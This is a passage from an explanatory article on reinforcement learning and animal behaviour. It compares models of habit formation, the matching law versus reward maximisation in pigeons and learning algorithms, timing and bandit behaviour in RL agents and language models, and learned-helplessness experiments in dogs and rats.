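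In simulations with the same chance of reward per press, g reached about 0.4 by the third session on a ratio schedule and stayed close to zero on an interval schedule. The model also reproduces the 1983 finding that, after devaluation, ratio-trained rats still pressed about as much as interval-trained ones. This is expected if both groups had equally strong habits and only the ratio-trained rats had a goal-directed system that added to their pressing.

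The model can also explain why long training often turns actions into habits. As a rat becomes practised, it presses at a steadier rate, which weakens the correlation between pressing and reward. Suppose a rat averages 10 presses per sample and each press has a 5% chance of reward. If the number of presses has a standard deviation of 5, its expected correlation with reward is about 0.34. If the standard deviation falls to 1, the correlation falls to about 0.07, even though the rat has as much control over reward as before. Like the agent that presses the perfect lever every time, the rat varies its pressing too little to produce much evidence of that control.

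When food stops, the samples in memory soon contain no rewards, and the correlation is undefined. The model then leaves g unchanged, while h falls below zero until pressing stops. This implies that goal-directed knowledge survives after the behaviour has disappeared. Rescorla found evidence of this in rats in 1993. He extinguished a response by withholding its food, then restored it with a different food. Devaluing the original food still reduced that response, by about as much as it reduced a response he had never extinguished.

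Perez and Dickinson acknowledge that their model doesn't account for some findings. It predicts that after long training, rats should press equally fast on ratio and interval schedules with the same chance of reward. But ratio-trained rats continue to press faster, probably because interval schedules reward pauses and the model's habit system can't learn when to press. A special interval schedule that doesn't reward pauses should remove this difference. It did in two experiments with rats, but not in a third or in one with people. The model also can't represent rules such as a lever bringing one food when a light is on and another when a tone plays, though rats can learn them.

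### Habits from repetition alone

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed in 2019 that habits don't depend on reward at all. In their model, the habit system simply learns to repeat whatever the animal does in a situation. Bogacz (2020), in *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, describes the update rule, which can be written as

H ← H + α(x − H),

where H is the habitual tendency to take an action, and x is 1 if the animal has just taken that action and 0 if it hasn't. With α = 0.1 and a starting value of 0, ten repetitions in a row raise H to 0.65, and twenty raise it to 0.88. Reward affects the habit only indirectly, because a separate goal-directed system learns which actions pay and chooses them often enough for the habit system to copy.

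On its own, this rule predicts the wrong result for the 1983 experiment. The ratio-trained rats pressed faster, so they had more repetitions from which to form a habit, but their behavior was goal-directed. Miller and colleagues therefore also used the feedback functions. On an interval schedule, a wide range of pressing rates earns nearly the same reward, so the goal-directed system only weakly favors any one rate and repetition has more influence. Bogacz calls this explanation elegant, but Perez and Dickinson object that it depends on arbitrary assumptions added to the model for this purpose.

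The best evidence for a habit system of this kind comes from the brain. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a sound was mostly high or low. They recorded dopamine, a chemical that many brain cells use to signal that a prediction was wrong. In one region, the ventral striatum, it rose, as usual, when a reward was better than expected. In another, the tail of the striatum, it rose when the mouse moved, and the size of the reward made no significant difference. This second signal behaved as x − H should, shrinking as the mice learned which movement to make after each sound and growing again when a familiar movement followed an unfamiliar noise.

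Greenstreet and colleagues also triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice chose one side. The stimulation did not affect the choice it accompanied, but over a session the mice became more likely to choose that side. The same stimulation at the time of the outcome had no effect. In computer models, a system that learned only from this signal never mastered the task, because it kept repeating its initial random choices. A reward-based system learned faster when combined with this one.

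The experiment shows that mouse brains contain a teaching signal for repetition. It didn't compare ratio and interval schedules, so it supports the update rule more than the explanation of why the schedules differ. People also show signs of a similar tendency. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) describes a bias towards repeating actions that doesn't depend directly on past rewards.

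### Trusting the more reliable system

Bogacz adopts the idea that habits copy past actions but explains the effect of schedules differently. In his model, the animal chooses how intensely to act, for example how fast to press. Its goal-directed system treats reward as proportional to the pressing rate, so it predicts a reward of qB from pressing at rate B. Its habit system predicts that the animal will press at its usual rate, h. Each system also tracks the variance of its own prediction errors, v_goal or v_habit, as a measure of its reliability.

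If the animal wants an amount of reward R, it chooses the rate that best satisfies both systems:

B = (qR / v_goal + h / v_habit) / (q² / v_goal + 1 / v_habit).

When q is 1, this is an average of R and h, weighted toward the more reliable system. Suppose the animal wants 2 units of reward and usually presses at a rate of 2. Devaluation reduces R to zero, with the following results.

| Case | v_goal | v_habit | Rate before devaluation | Rate after |
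|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally reliable systems | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Less reliable reward predictions | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| More reliable habit | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.6 |

Bogacz argues that interval schedules produce the second case. On a ratio schedule, reward is proportional to the pressing rate, so the goal-directed system can predict it accurately. On an interval schedule, reward levels off as the pressing rate rises, so the system's linear prediction doesn't fit. Its errors grow, and the habit system gains influence. Long training produces the third case, because the animal's actions become more predictable. In simulations, devaluation had less effect on pressing after 360 training trials than after 120, as in an earlier experiment with rats.

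The argument about schedules holds only if the animal varies its pressing rate. At a constant 20 presses a minute, a straight line can predict the average reward on an interval schedule just as well as on a ratio schedule. This is a difficulty for Bogacz's account, because practised animals tend to press steadily and are also the most likely to have habits. Perez and Dickinson's model doesn't have this difficulty, because steady pressing removes the correlation that supports goal-directed control.

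### Are habits stored values?

Many researchers identify habits with model-free reinforcement learning. A model-free learner stores a value for each action based on past rewards, but doesn't represent what the action leads to. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (2021) describes the resulting behaviour as a response to past rewards rather than current goals. A model-based learner instead works out the likely consequences of each action when it has to choose.

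This gives a simple explanation of devaluation. Suppose pressing has a stored value of 1 and the pellet then becomes disgusting. A model-based learner predicts that pressing will produce a disgusting pellet and stops. A model-free learner still has a stored value of 1, and that value will change only after it presses and gets the pellet again. Since the test delivers no pellets, the model-free learner keeps pressing at first. In the influential version by Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), the more certain of the two systems takes control, so habits can take over as the stored values become more reliable.

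Most of the algorithms described so far, including Q-learning and PPO, are model-free, though a language model trained with one might still work out consequences from other knowledge. But model-free learning has trouble explaining the animal habits in the 1983 experiment. The stored values depend mainly on how likely each press is to produce a reward, and the first comparison made that likelihood equal for both schedules. Niv and colleagues later extended the approach to explain why animals press faster on ratio schedules. In their model, an animal keeps speeding up until the extra reward no longer justifies the extra effort, and this point comes sooner on an interval schedule. But Perez and Dickinson point out that this account is still model-free, so it can't explain why only ratio-trained animals respond to devaluation.

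Evidence from people also suggests that model-free learning does not produce habits. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reviews three studies that used a decision task to estimate how much each person relied on model-based and model-free learning. People who relied more on model-based learning did better on devaluation tests, but reliance on model-free learning was unrelated to performance. If model-free learning produced habits, people who relied on it more should have done worse.

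Bogacz adds an anatomical objection to the idea that the habit system learns stored values. Such a system would need signals of reward prediction errors, but habits depend on the dorsolateral striatum, which gets its dopamine mainly from cells that signal these errors less often than the cells supplying other parts of the striatum.

### Changing the correlation directly

If the correlation between pressing and reward determines whether an action is goal-directed, changing the correlation should change the result of the devaluation test. Garr, Bushra and colleagues (2019) tested this prediction in rats in *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation*. In their first experiment, one group experienced a strong correlation and another a weak one, both on interval schedules, and both groups were goal-directed. A second experiment repeated the comparison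 with less frequent rewards, and both groups seemed to have habits.

A third experiment, reported in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues, 2025), confirmed that the frequency of reward mattered. After moderate training, rats were sensitive to devaluation on a 15-second interval schedule but not on a 45-second one. With more training, they became sensitive on the 45-second schedule too, so long training on interval schedules led to goal-directed action.

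These results are strong evidence against Perez and Dickinson's account, because the experimenters changed the quantity that should matter on that account. Pérez's finding that people press faster on ratio schedules doesn't offset this evidence, since pressing speed is a different measure from sensitivity to devaluation. The effect of long training is also a problem for the other accounts, which all predict that practice strengthens habits.

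Researchers disagree about whether results from fixed-interval schedules support the correlation account. On a fixed interval, the reward becomes available after the same delay each time, while on a random interval the delay varies. The two schedules have similar overall feedback functions, but in a 2010 experiment by DeRusso and colleagues, long training produced habits only with random intervals. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* (2023) treats this as evidence against the correlation account. Perez and Dickinson count it as evidence for the account, because animals on a fixed interval pause after each reward and then press faster as the next one approaches, so within the last few minutes, fast pressing has gone with reward. Garr and colleagues also found that goal-directed action was stronger and appeared sooner with fixed intervals, but it eventually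 appeared with random ones too.

How predictable the reward is may matter more than any of these accounts suggest. In *Stimulus Control of Actions and Habits*, Thrailkill, Trask and colleagues (2018) rewarded rats on a 30-second interval schedule, but only while a signal was on. Pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions when the signals lasted 30 seconds, but it became a habit when they lasted 8 minutes. It also became a habit with 30-second signals if every signal included a reward, but not if only half did, even though the rats earned rewards at the same rate. Thrailkill and colleagues suggest that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once they can reliably expect the reward.

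### Two levers instead of one

Training with two levers can prevent habits even on interval schedules. In a 2010 experiment by Kosaki and Dickinson, one group of rats could press either of two levers, one for grain pellets and the other for sugar solution. A second group had a single lever that produced one of the foods, and received the other free at the same rate. After 20 sessions, devaluation reduced pressing in the two-lever group but not in the single-lever group. The result was the same when the two-lever rats had only one lever during the test, so the difference must have come from their training.

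Perez and Dickinson's model explains this well. The rats switched levers about every 10 seconds on average. While a rat is at the sugar lever, it makes no grain presses and gets no grain. When it switches, its grain presses and the grain it gets both increase. This keeps the correlation between presses and food high for each lever, however steadily the rat works. If both levers gave the same food, the rat would keep getting that food whichever lever it pressed, and the correlation would disappear. In 2004 Holland found that rats trained for a long time on two levers formed habits when both levers gave the same food, but not when the foods differed.

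Hu and colleagues tested how far this explanation extends by presenting the levers one at a time, so the rats never chose between them. Each of their three experiments used 24 rats and 15 training sessions. The levers gave different foods on identical schedules in the first two experiments, and the same food on different schedules in the third.

| Experiment | Average interval | Total rewards | Effect of devaluation |
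|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 seconds | 1,400 | Not significant |
| 1 | 90 seconds | 470 | Less pressing |
| 2 | 15 seconds | 470 | Less pressing |
| 2 | 90 seconds | 1,400 | Less pressing |
| 3, first lever | 15 seconds | 235 | Much less pressing |
| 3, second lever | 90 seconds | 700 | Less pressing |

Only the rats that received many rewards at a high rate seemed to form a habit. This result is tentative because the first experiment's direct test of whether devaluation affected the two groups differently was not statistically significant.

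The second experiment is hard to reconcile with Perez and Dickinson's model. The rats on 90-second intervals had the same lever for up to 24 minutes at a time, but the simulated memory covers less than 7 minutes. Most of the time it would hold experience with only one lever, with steady pressing and almost no correlation, so the rats should have formed habits. Hu and colleagues suggest that memory must be able to combine separate periods of training. The third experiment's results differ from Holland's, since rats remained goal-directed when both levers gave the same food. Hu and colleagues think the different schedules may have helped the rats tell the levers apart.

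In the third experiment, devaluation had a larger effect on pressing of the lever with more frequent rewards, but that lever also received more presses afterwards. Hu and colleagues propose that frequent rewards strengthen both goal-directed control and habit faster. On rich schedules, goal-directed control would then rise sooner and also give way to habit sooner. This could also explain Garr and colleagues' results, if their rats on lean schedules hadn't yet become goal-directed after moderate training. But Hu and colleagues call the idea speculative, and without a prediction of when each change should happen, it can fit almost any result.

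The table shows how the four accounts deal with the main findings.

| Finding | Correlation (Perez and Dickinson) | Repetition (Miller and colleagues) | Reliability (Bogacz) | Stored values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval schedules produce habits more readily, even with matched rewards | Yes | Only with the feedback functions added | Only if pressing rates vary | No |
| Long training on one lever often produces habits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
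| Two levers with different foods prevent habits | Yes, if the animal switches often | Not by repetition alone | Not by repetition alone | Possibly, as there are more values to learn |
| A dopamine signal teaches mice to repeat actions regardless of reward | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Long training on interval schedules sometimes produces goal-directed action | No | No | No | No |

Perez and Dickinson's account explains the most findings about schedules, but Garr and colleagues' experiments contradict its central claim. The repetition accounts have better neural evidence for how habits form, but they explain less well why the schedule matters. A combined account might do better. Habits would come from repeating past actions, while the goal-directed system would respond to something other than the overall correlation between action and reward, such as how closely and predictably reward follows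 the action.

### Habits are hard to produce in people

In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who pressed buttons for snacks over three days were less sensitive to devaluation than people who had trained for one day. De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits through longer training and failed each time. In one experiment, participants pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks, with either 2 or 33 practice trials for each warning signal. The experimenters then disconnected one of the shock devices. Participants with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal that had prevented its shocks.

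Two of the attempts repeated the snack experiment. In the second, participants trained for one day made about 2,100 presses on average, and those trained for three days made about 11,400. Both groups then ate one of the two snacks until they wanted no more, and afterwards cut back on pressing for it by similar amounts. A statistical comparison favoured the amount of training having no effect by almost four to one. Participants still made some presses for the unwanted snack, possibly out of habit, but more training didn't increase these presses.

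Later work has mostly agreed. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pool and colleagues also found no effect of longer training in a study across several laboratories, with the analysis plan registered in advance. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) used a different test, in which responding began to prevent the reward, and didn't find habits either. However, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports a procedure that did produce them.

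Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also question some of the apparent successes. If devaluation is too weak, a person may still want the snack a little and press for it deliberately, but researchers would count this as a habit. This could also affect comparisons between groups if one group ends up wanting the outcome more than the other.

People may also form habits in these experiments without showing them. De Wit and colleagues suggest that healthy adults can easily override a habit when they have time to think and know what the experimenter wants. In their snack experiments, each day began with a reminder that participants could stop pressing if they no longer wanted the food. Most of their tasks also used two responses for two outcomes, the arrangement that kept Kosaki and Dickinson's rats goal-directed. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024) cites evidence that people can't override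 habitual responses when they have to answer within about 600 milliseconds, so tests under time pressure may detect habits better.

The training may have been too short to form habits. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form an everyday habit, with a range of 18 to 254 days. The longest training in their own snack experiments lasted three days.

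## When does a learner settle for less than the best reward rate?

Extra presses on an interval schedule bring almost no additional reward, so an animal with a ratio lever and an interval lever should usually spend most of its presses on the ratio lever. Pigeons given this choice respond too often on the interval schedule, and some learning algorithms make the same mistake. They respond to the average reward from each option, but the best choice depends on how much reward one more response would add.

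### The matching law

In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein let hungry pigeons peck at two keys, each on its own interval schedule. Prelec (1982), in *Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function*, gives the relation that Herrnstein found:

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂),

where B₁ and B₂ are the rates of pecking at the two keys and R₁ and R₂ are the rates of reward from them. A key that supplied two thirds of the food got two thirds of the pecks. This is the matching law. It describes the choices of many species, including mice, monkeys and people, though *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* notes that animals usually choose the better option somewhat less often than the law predicts.

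Rearranging the equation gives R₁/B₁ = R₂/B₂, so a response earns the same average reward on either option. Herrnstein stated the law in this form in *Rational Choice Theory* (1990) and argued that it describes how animals and people actually behave, whereas maximising describes how they should.

Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, point out that the matching law is easy to confuse with probability matching. If two options give a reward with fixed probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a probability matcher picks the first 80% of the time. This violates the matching law because the two options never give the same average reward per choice. A learner can satisfy the law here only by choosing one option every time.

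### A ratio option beside an interval option

Suppose a learner makes 60 responses a minute. Each response to the ratio option earns 0.05 rewards on average, and B responses a minute to the interval option earn B/(B + 1) rewards a minute, as on the one-minute schedule described earlier.

| Interval responses per minute | Average reward per interval response | Extra reward per added interval response | Total rewards per minute |
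|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 3.5 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 3.0 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.0006 | 2.0 |

A learner that matches equalises the average reward per response across its options. Setting 1/(B + 1) equal to 0.05 gives B = 19, and the learner earns 3.0 rewards a minute. It would earn the most by equalising the reward that one more response would add on each option. Setting 1/(B + 1)² equal to 0.05 gives B of about 3.5 and a total of about 3.6 rewards a minute.

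The matching learner would also earn 3.0 if it ignored the interval option completely. Prelec proved that a matcher using a ratio option gets the same total reward whatever else is available. If the average interval fell to 30 seconds, a matcher would move 38 responses to the interval option and still earn 3.0, while the best possible total would rise to 4.2.

### Testing pigeons

Herrnstein's original arrangement can't show whether animals match or maximise. Prelec considered a three-minute and a six-minute interval schedule, with 100 responses a minute divided between them. Matching and maximising both predict a two-to-one division in favour of the richer schedule, which earns 29.56 rewards an hour. An even division earns 29.51. The hourly total varies by about five rewards by chance, so a pigeon would need hundreds of hours to notice the difference. Pigeons often start to match within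 a session or two, which suggests that they don't learn to match by comparing totals.

In 1979 Herrnstein and Heyman ran the more revealing test, giving pigeons one ratio key and one interval key. By Prelec's account, the pigeons gave up about 60 rewards an hour, or 30% of their total. They roughly matched, with a bias of 1.8 towards the ratio key, meaning that the ratio of ratio-key to interval-key pecks was 1.8 times the same ratio for rewards. A learner in the worked case above would need a bias of about 4.5 to reach the optimum.

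Three of the conditions combined the same ratio schedule, one reward per 30 pecks on average, with different interval schedules. Two of the four birds used the ratio key enough to test the prediction that the total would stay constant. As the interval key went from offering 90 rewards an hour to 120 and then 240, these birds collected an average of 269, 249 and 271 an hour from both keys together. The interval key ended up offering 150 more rewards an hour, but the birds' total rose by only 2. Two birds are a small sample, but they would have earned many of the extra rewards if they had kept pecking as before.

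### The defence from leisure

Defenders of maximisation replied that pigeons want more than food. Rachlin and colleagues suggested in 1980 that an interval schedule leaves more free time for the same amount of food, so a bird that values both might reasonably prefer it. Prelec answered that a bird's free time depends on its total pecking, whichever key it pecks. Valuing free time could make it peck less overall, but wouldn't change the best way to divide the remaining pecks. He added that if interval pecks take a different amount of effort, the data suggest they take more, which should push a maximiser towards the ratio key.

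Green, Rachlin and Hanson (1983), in *Matching and Maximizing with Concurrent Ratio-Interval Schedules*, tried to settle the matter by removing most of the difference in leisure. On an ordinary ratio-interval pair, the interval timer keeps running while the animal works on the ratio schedule. They reproduced this using ratio schedules only. Responses to one option advanced only its own schedule, while responses to the other advanced both. The pigeons favoured the option that advanced both, as maximisation predicts.

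A later experiment, reported in *Is There a Decisive Test Between Matching and Maximizing?* (Rachlin, Green and Tormey, 1988), contradicted both simple matching and strict maximising. Pigeons could earn rewards only while working on the ratio option and collect them only at the interval option. A simple matcher would spend all its time at the interval option, where the food appeared, and so earn nothing. The birds spent about 25% of their time on the ratio option but earned only about a third of what a strict maximiser would have. Rachlin and colleagues explained this as maximising with a discount for delay, since the birds had to switch options before collecting food earned on the ratio option. They concluded that matching and maximising are compatible descriptions rather than rival theories.

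Discounting is plausible, but it makes maximisation harder to refute, because a steep enough discount can explain a large loss. Another of Prelec's arguments doesn't depend on a choice between keys. One pigeon pecked 72 times a minute on an interval schedule that averaged 5.4 minutes. At that speed, each extra reward took about 150,000 extra pecks. A maximiser should then peck just as fast on a ratio schedule that gives one reward per 150,000 pecks, but no one expects a pigeon to do that.

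### Why some learning rules match

In *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity* (2006), Loewenstein and Seung proved that matching follows from a broad class of rules for changing the connections between brain cells. These rules strengthen a connection in proportion to the covariance between reward and neural activity, that is, how far the two rise and fall together. The simplest case is activity A that equals 1 when the learner picks an option and 0 otherwise. If it picks the option with probability p, then

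Cov(R, A) = p × (average reward after picking the option − average reward overall).

Learning stops when every option the learner still chooses pays exactly the overall average reward, a condition known as the matching law.

The policy-gradient update for a single lever is also a covariance rule. It multiplies the reward by 1 − p after a press and by −p otherwise, which is A − p, and the average of that product is Cov(R, A). The earlier derivation of this update assumed that each action has a fixed mean reward r(a). On an interval schedule, r(a) falls as the learner picks the option more often, so the gradient of the average reward has a second term:

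∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a) + Σ π(a) ∇r(a).

Sakai and Fukai proved that any rule that solves for ∇J = 0 but leaves out the second term will settle on matching. In the worked case, at 19 interval responses, an added response earns 0.05 on average, the same as on the ratio option, so the first term is zero. The added response also reduces what the other 19 earn by a total of 0.0475, but a learner that ignores this loss stays at 19.

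According to Loewenstein and Seung's theorem, the rule maximises the reward rate instead if it adds up the covariances between the present reward and all past activity. A recent response on the interval option tends to go with a lower reward now, which lowers the sum for that option.

Real synapses may not follow either rule exactly. *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity* points out that a synapse has to subtract an average to compute a covariance, and probably does so incompletely. The unsubtracted part would constantly strengthen the connection and could push it far from the matching point.

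Sakai and Fukai compared several algorithms on a task where the chance of reward depends on the current choice and the one before it.

| Current choice | Chance of reward if the last choice was 1 | Chance of reward if the last choice was 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A learner that ignores its last choice does best by choosing option 1 at random a quarter of the time, which yields 0.45 rewards per choice. The matching point is choosing option 1 three quarters of the time, where both options yield 0.25. An actor-critic agent with no information about its past choices settled at the matching point, as did a policy-gradient learner without a critic. Q-learning, which estimates each option's value and favours the higher one, did not match. With the strongest preference for the higher estimate, it ended up choosing only option 2, which yields 0.4, more than matching but less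 than the best random mix.

The best division of choices is unstable because any single choice could earn more by departing from it, which is not the case at the matching point. *Operant Matching as a Nash Equilibrium of an Intertemporal Game* (Loewenstein, Prelec and Seung, 2009) treats a learner as a series of selves, one per choice, who know nothing about earlier choices and care only about their own reward. At the optimum in the worked case, an interval response earns 0.22 and a ratio response 0.05, so any one self would do better to pick the interval option. As more selves pick it, its reward falls to 0.05, and they then earn less on average than at the optimum, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Loewenstein and colleagues claim only that animals may fail to connect their past choices with their present rewards, not that they lack memory or foresight.

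### Knowing how long it has been

A learner that remembers when it last tried an option can treat that time as part of the state. Prelec gives an example with two dishes on a restaurant menu, one equally good every day and the other more enjoyable after a break. In his numerical version, option A gives a reward with probability 0.03 on every trial. A reward becomes available at option B with probability 0.02 per trial and stays available until the learner picks B. After n trials without picking B, the learner therefore has a probability of 1 − 0.98ⁿ⁺¹ of getting a reward if it picks B next.

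The table adds the best random mix to Prelec's three strategies.

| Strategy | Choices | Rewards per 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Match average payoffs | B on about 66% of trials, if choosing at random | 3.00 |
| Count trials and take the better chance now | A and B in turn | 3.48 |
| Choose at random with the best mix | B on about 10% of trials | 4.40 |
| Count trials and allow for future rewards | Twelve As, then one B | 4.55 |

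A learner that counts trials but considers only the next reward still falls short of the best reward rate. It goes back to B too soon, because after a single A, B is already more likely to be rewarded. Most of the gain comes from taking into account that choosing B now lowers its later reward, which a learner can do even without counting.

The count still helps in practice because it makes the problem easier to learn. Once the state includes everything about past choices that affects reward, each action in each state has fixed consequences, and the term that matching leaves out disappears. Sakai and Fukai showed this in a task where reward depended on the current choice and the two before it. The best sequence, two 1s followed by two 2s, earns 0.9 per choice. An actor-critic agent that could see its last two choices reached this maximum. Agents that saw only the last choice, or no past choices,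 earned less than the best rate possible with the information they had.

This quickly becomes difficult with many options. *Recovering Bandits* (2019) studies a recommendation system in which a product's appeal depends on how long ago the user last saw it. The system has to track a separate delay for every product, and finding the best long sequence of recommendations is intractable even if the system knows exactly how each product's appeal recovers.

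Matching needs far less information than maximising. In simulated choices among two to ten interval options, *Matching provides efficient decisions* reports that a matcher got 86.7% of the possible gain after evaluating the options once, while a maximiser needed an average of 29 evaluations to do as well. This test favours matching, which is close to optimal when every option is an interval schedule. Still, an animal that often meets such conditions may lose little by matching everywhere.

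### Can artificial agents keep time?

The value of timing depends on how regular the interval is. In the worked case, a learner that checks the interval option about every 21 seconds earns 3.7 rewards a minute, only slightly more than the 3.6 from checking at random. If each reward instead became available exactly one minute after the last collection, a learner with a perfect clock could check the interval option once a minute and earn 3.95.

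Agents can learn to keep time without a built-in clock. *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019) trained two kinds of neural network to reproduce time intervals. Recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, developed internal units that worked as counters. Feedforward networks have no such memory, but they solved the task by moving in regular patterns and using their position as a clock.

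*Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of timing tasks based on a cooking game. In the fixed-interval task, an agent puts an onion in an oven, waits between 4 and 24 steps for soup, and delivers it for a reward of 1. The oven doesn't show when the soup is ready, and checking early carries no penalty. All the agents learned with PPO. The feedforward agent began checking almost at once and continued until the soup came out. Recurrent agents with enough memory waited before checking, and waited longer when the soup took longer.

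Both strategies deliver the soup, so waiting here is evidence that the agent tracks time, but not that it earns reward at a higher rate. Timing mattered more in a task where the agent had to choose a delivery counter based on whether the oven had run for a short or a long time. Among runs that learned to deliver soup, the feedforward agent succeeded at the timing part in 8.3%, while the various recurrent agents did so in 75% to 100%. None of the recurrent agents fully reproduced the error pattern seen in people and animals, in which the spread of responses grows in proportion to the interval.

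These timing tasks don't offer a second source of reward, so they can't show whether an agent matches or maximises. Foraging tasks come closer to testing this, because an agent has to decide when to leave a patch whose rewards are running out. *Reinforcement Learning for Active Matter* (2025) describes deep reinforcement learning agents that, like animals, stayed longer in each patch when the patches were further apart. The agents' behaviour was close to optimal once the researchers allowed for discounting. This agrees with Sakai and Fukai's result, since an agent that can see how its patch is declining and values later rewards has most of what it needs to avoid matching.

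The recent paper *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* tested language models on a simpler choice. Each option gave a reward with a fixed probability, so a model's choices couldn't change the odds as they do on an interval schedule. The repetition described earlier usually began with the first-named option, which the models almost always tried first and which early rewards then reinforced. Once one option was clearly better, the models rarely checked the other.

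Language models also have trouble choosing at random, which a matcher would need to do if it couldn't remember its choices. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) told six models to choose between two actions with stated probabilities. When the probabilities were equal and the models could see their earlier choices, five picked the named action 49% to 55% of the time. But they switched actions on 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, whereas random choices would switch on half. When the probabilities were unequal, most models chose the more likely action nearly every time.

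Regular switching would earn 3.48 rewards a minute on Prelec's schedule, more than matching does. A model that settled on one option and never checked the other would earn less than regular switching. In the worked case, it would earn 3.0 rewards a minute if it settled on the ratio option, the same as a matcher, but only about 1 if early rewards led it to settle on the interval option.

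## Does earlier control over reward change how a model learns later?

Control over reward affects how well a learner does at its current task, and may also affect how quickly it learns a different task later. Psychologists found such an effect in dogs in the 1960s, using electric shocks instead of rewards. In 2026 Schulz found a related effect in copies of a small language model, though the results differed from those in dogs in one important way.

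### The yoked dogs

In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) gave 64 shocks to two groups of eight dogs strapped in a harness. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. The second, yoked group had the same panels, but pressing did nothing, and each shock lasted as long as the first group's average on that trial. A third group of eight dogs received no shocks in the harness.

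A day later, all 24 dogs had ten trials in a box divided by a shoulder-high barrier. In each trial, the lights went out, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. A dog could end the shock by jumping the barrier, or avoid it by jumping before it began.

| Group | Average time to jump | Average failures in 10 trials | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the shocks | 27.0 seconds | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
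| Yoked | 48.2 seconds | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No earlier shocks | 25.9 seconds | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

Seligman and Maier called their explanation learned "helplessness". In the harness, a shock was equally likely to end whether or not a yoked dog pressed the panel, so the contingency was zero. They argued that the dogs learned this and expected the same in the box, so they had little reason to try. The earlier learning also seemed to stop the dogs from noticing that jumping worked. A yoked dog would occasionally jump and end a shock, then go back to sitting through later ones.

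In a second experiment, dogs that had first escaped shocks in the box later escaped normally, even after a session of inescapable shocks in the harness. Dogs whose first shocks in the box were inescapable did not have this protection. The protection therefore came from the earlier control, not just from familiarity with the box.

### Which dogs learned something?

The dogs with control did about as well as dogs that had never been in the harness. Two explanations fit these results. Either control had taught the dogs nothing important and the yoked dogs had learned something harmful, or prolonged shock makes any animal passive and the dogs with control had learned to overcome this. Maier and Seligman originally held the first explanation but adopted the second in 2016. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the evidence that changed their minds.

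In the decisive experiment, researchers silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats ended shocks by turning a wheel. The rats learned to turn the wheel as well as usual, but later they had as much trouble escaping in a new box as yoked rats did. Silencing made no difference to yoked rats or to rats that received no shocks. The original explanation can't account for this, because the rats that turned the wheel could end every shock and had no reason to learn that nothing worked. In a later experiment, researchers activated the same region in rats during inescapable shocks, and those rats escaped well afterwards.

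Baratta and colleagues explain these results with a brain circuit. Prolonged shock strongly activates certain brainstem cells that release serotonin, which makes the animal passive and fearful. When the animal has control, the prefrontal cortex detects it and quiets these cells. After uncontrollable shock, the cells stay oversensitive for a few days, about as long as the passivity usually lasts. If the animal were passive because it had learned that it had no control, the passivity should have lasted longer.

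In rats, protection also depends on how the animal learns to end the shocks. Blocking learning in a brain region that supports goal-directed action removed the protection, though the rats still turned the wheel. Doing the same in a region that supports habits did not affect the protection. Female rats got no protection from control. They turned the wheel as well as males but relied mainly on the habit system. A drug that shifted them towards the goal-directed system gave them the protection.

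The original theory also predicted that free food would make animals slower to learn to work for food. The revised account does not predict this, because its mechanism starts with a response to stress.

### Why two animals are not a fair comparison

Yoked designs have a bias that Russell Church identified in 1964. As Schulz explains it, each shock ends when the animal with control responds, so the shocks suit that animal better than its partner.

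Suppose half of all animals are sensitive to long shocks and end them quickly, while the other half tolerate long shocks and respond slowly. Animals with control then get only shocks they can tolerate, but a sensitive animal yoked to a slow one gets shocks that are too long for it. With random pairing, this would harm a quarter of the yoked animals and none of those with control, even if control itself had no effect. Testing more pairs would measure this bias more precisely but would not remove it.

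Seligman and Maier's use of group averages doesn't remove the problem, because a sensitive yoked dog would still get longer shocks than it would have allowed. They also dropped two dogs that failed to learn to press the panel, but had no way to identify and drop similar dogs from the yoked group. The silencing experiment is less vulnerable to these problems because the rats with a silenced prefrontal cortex ended their own shocks, as the comparison rats did, and still became passive.

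### Identical copies of a language model

Schulz used copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to test whether control over reward changes plasticity, which is how fast a model learns from further training. The copies were identical when the experiment began.

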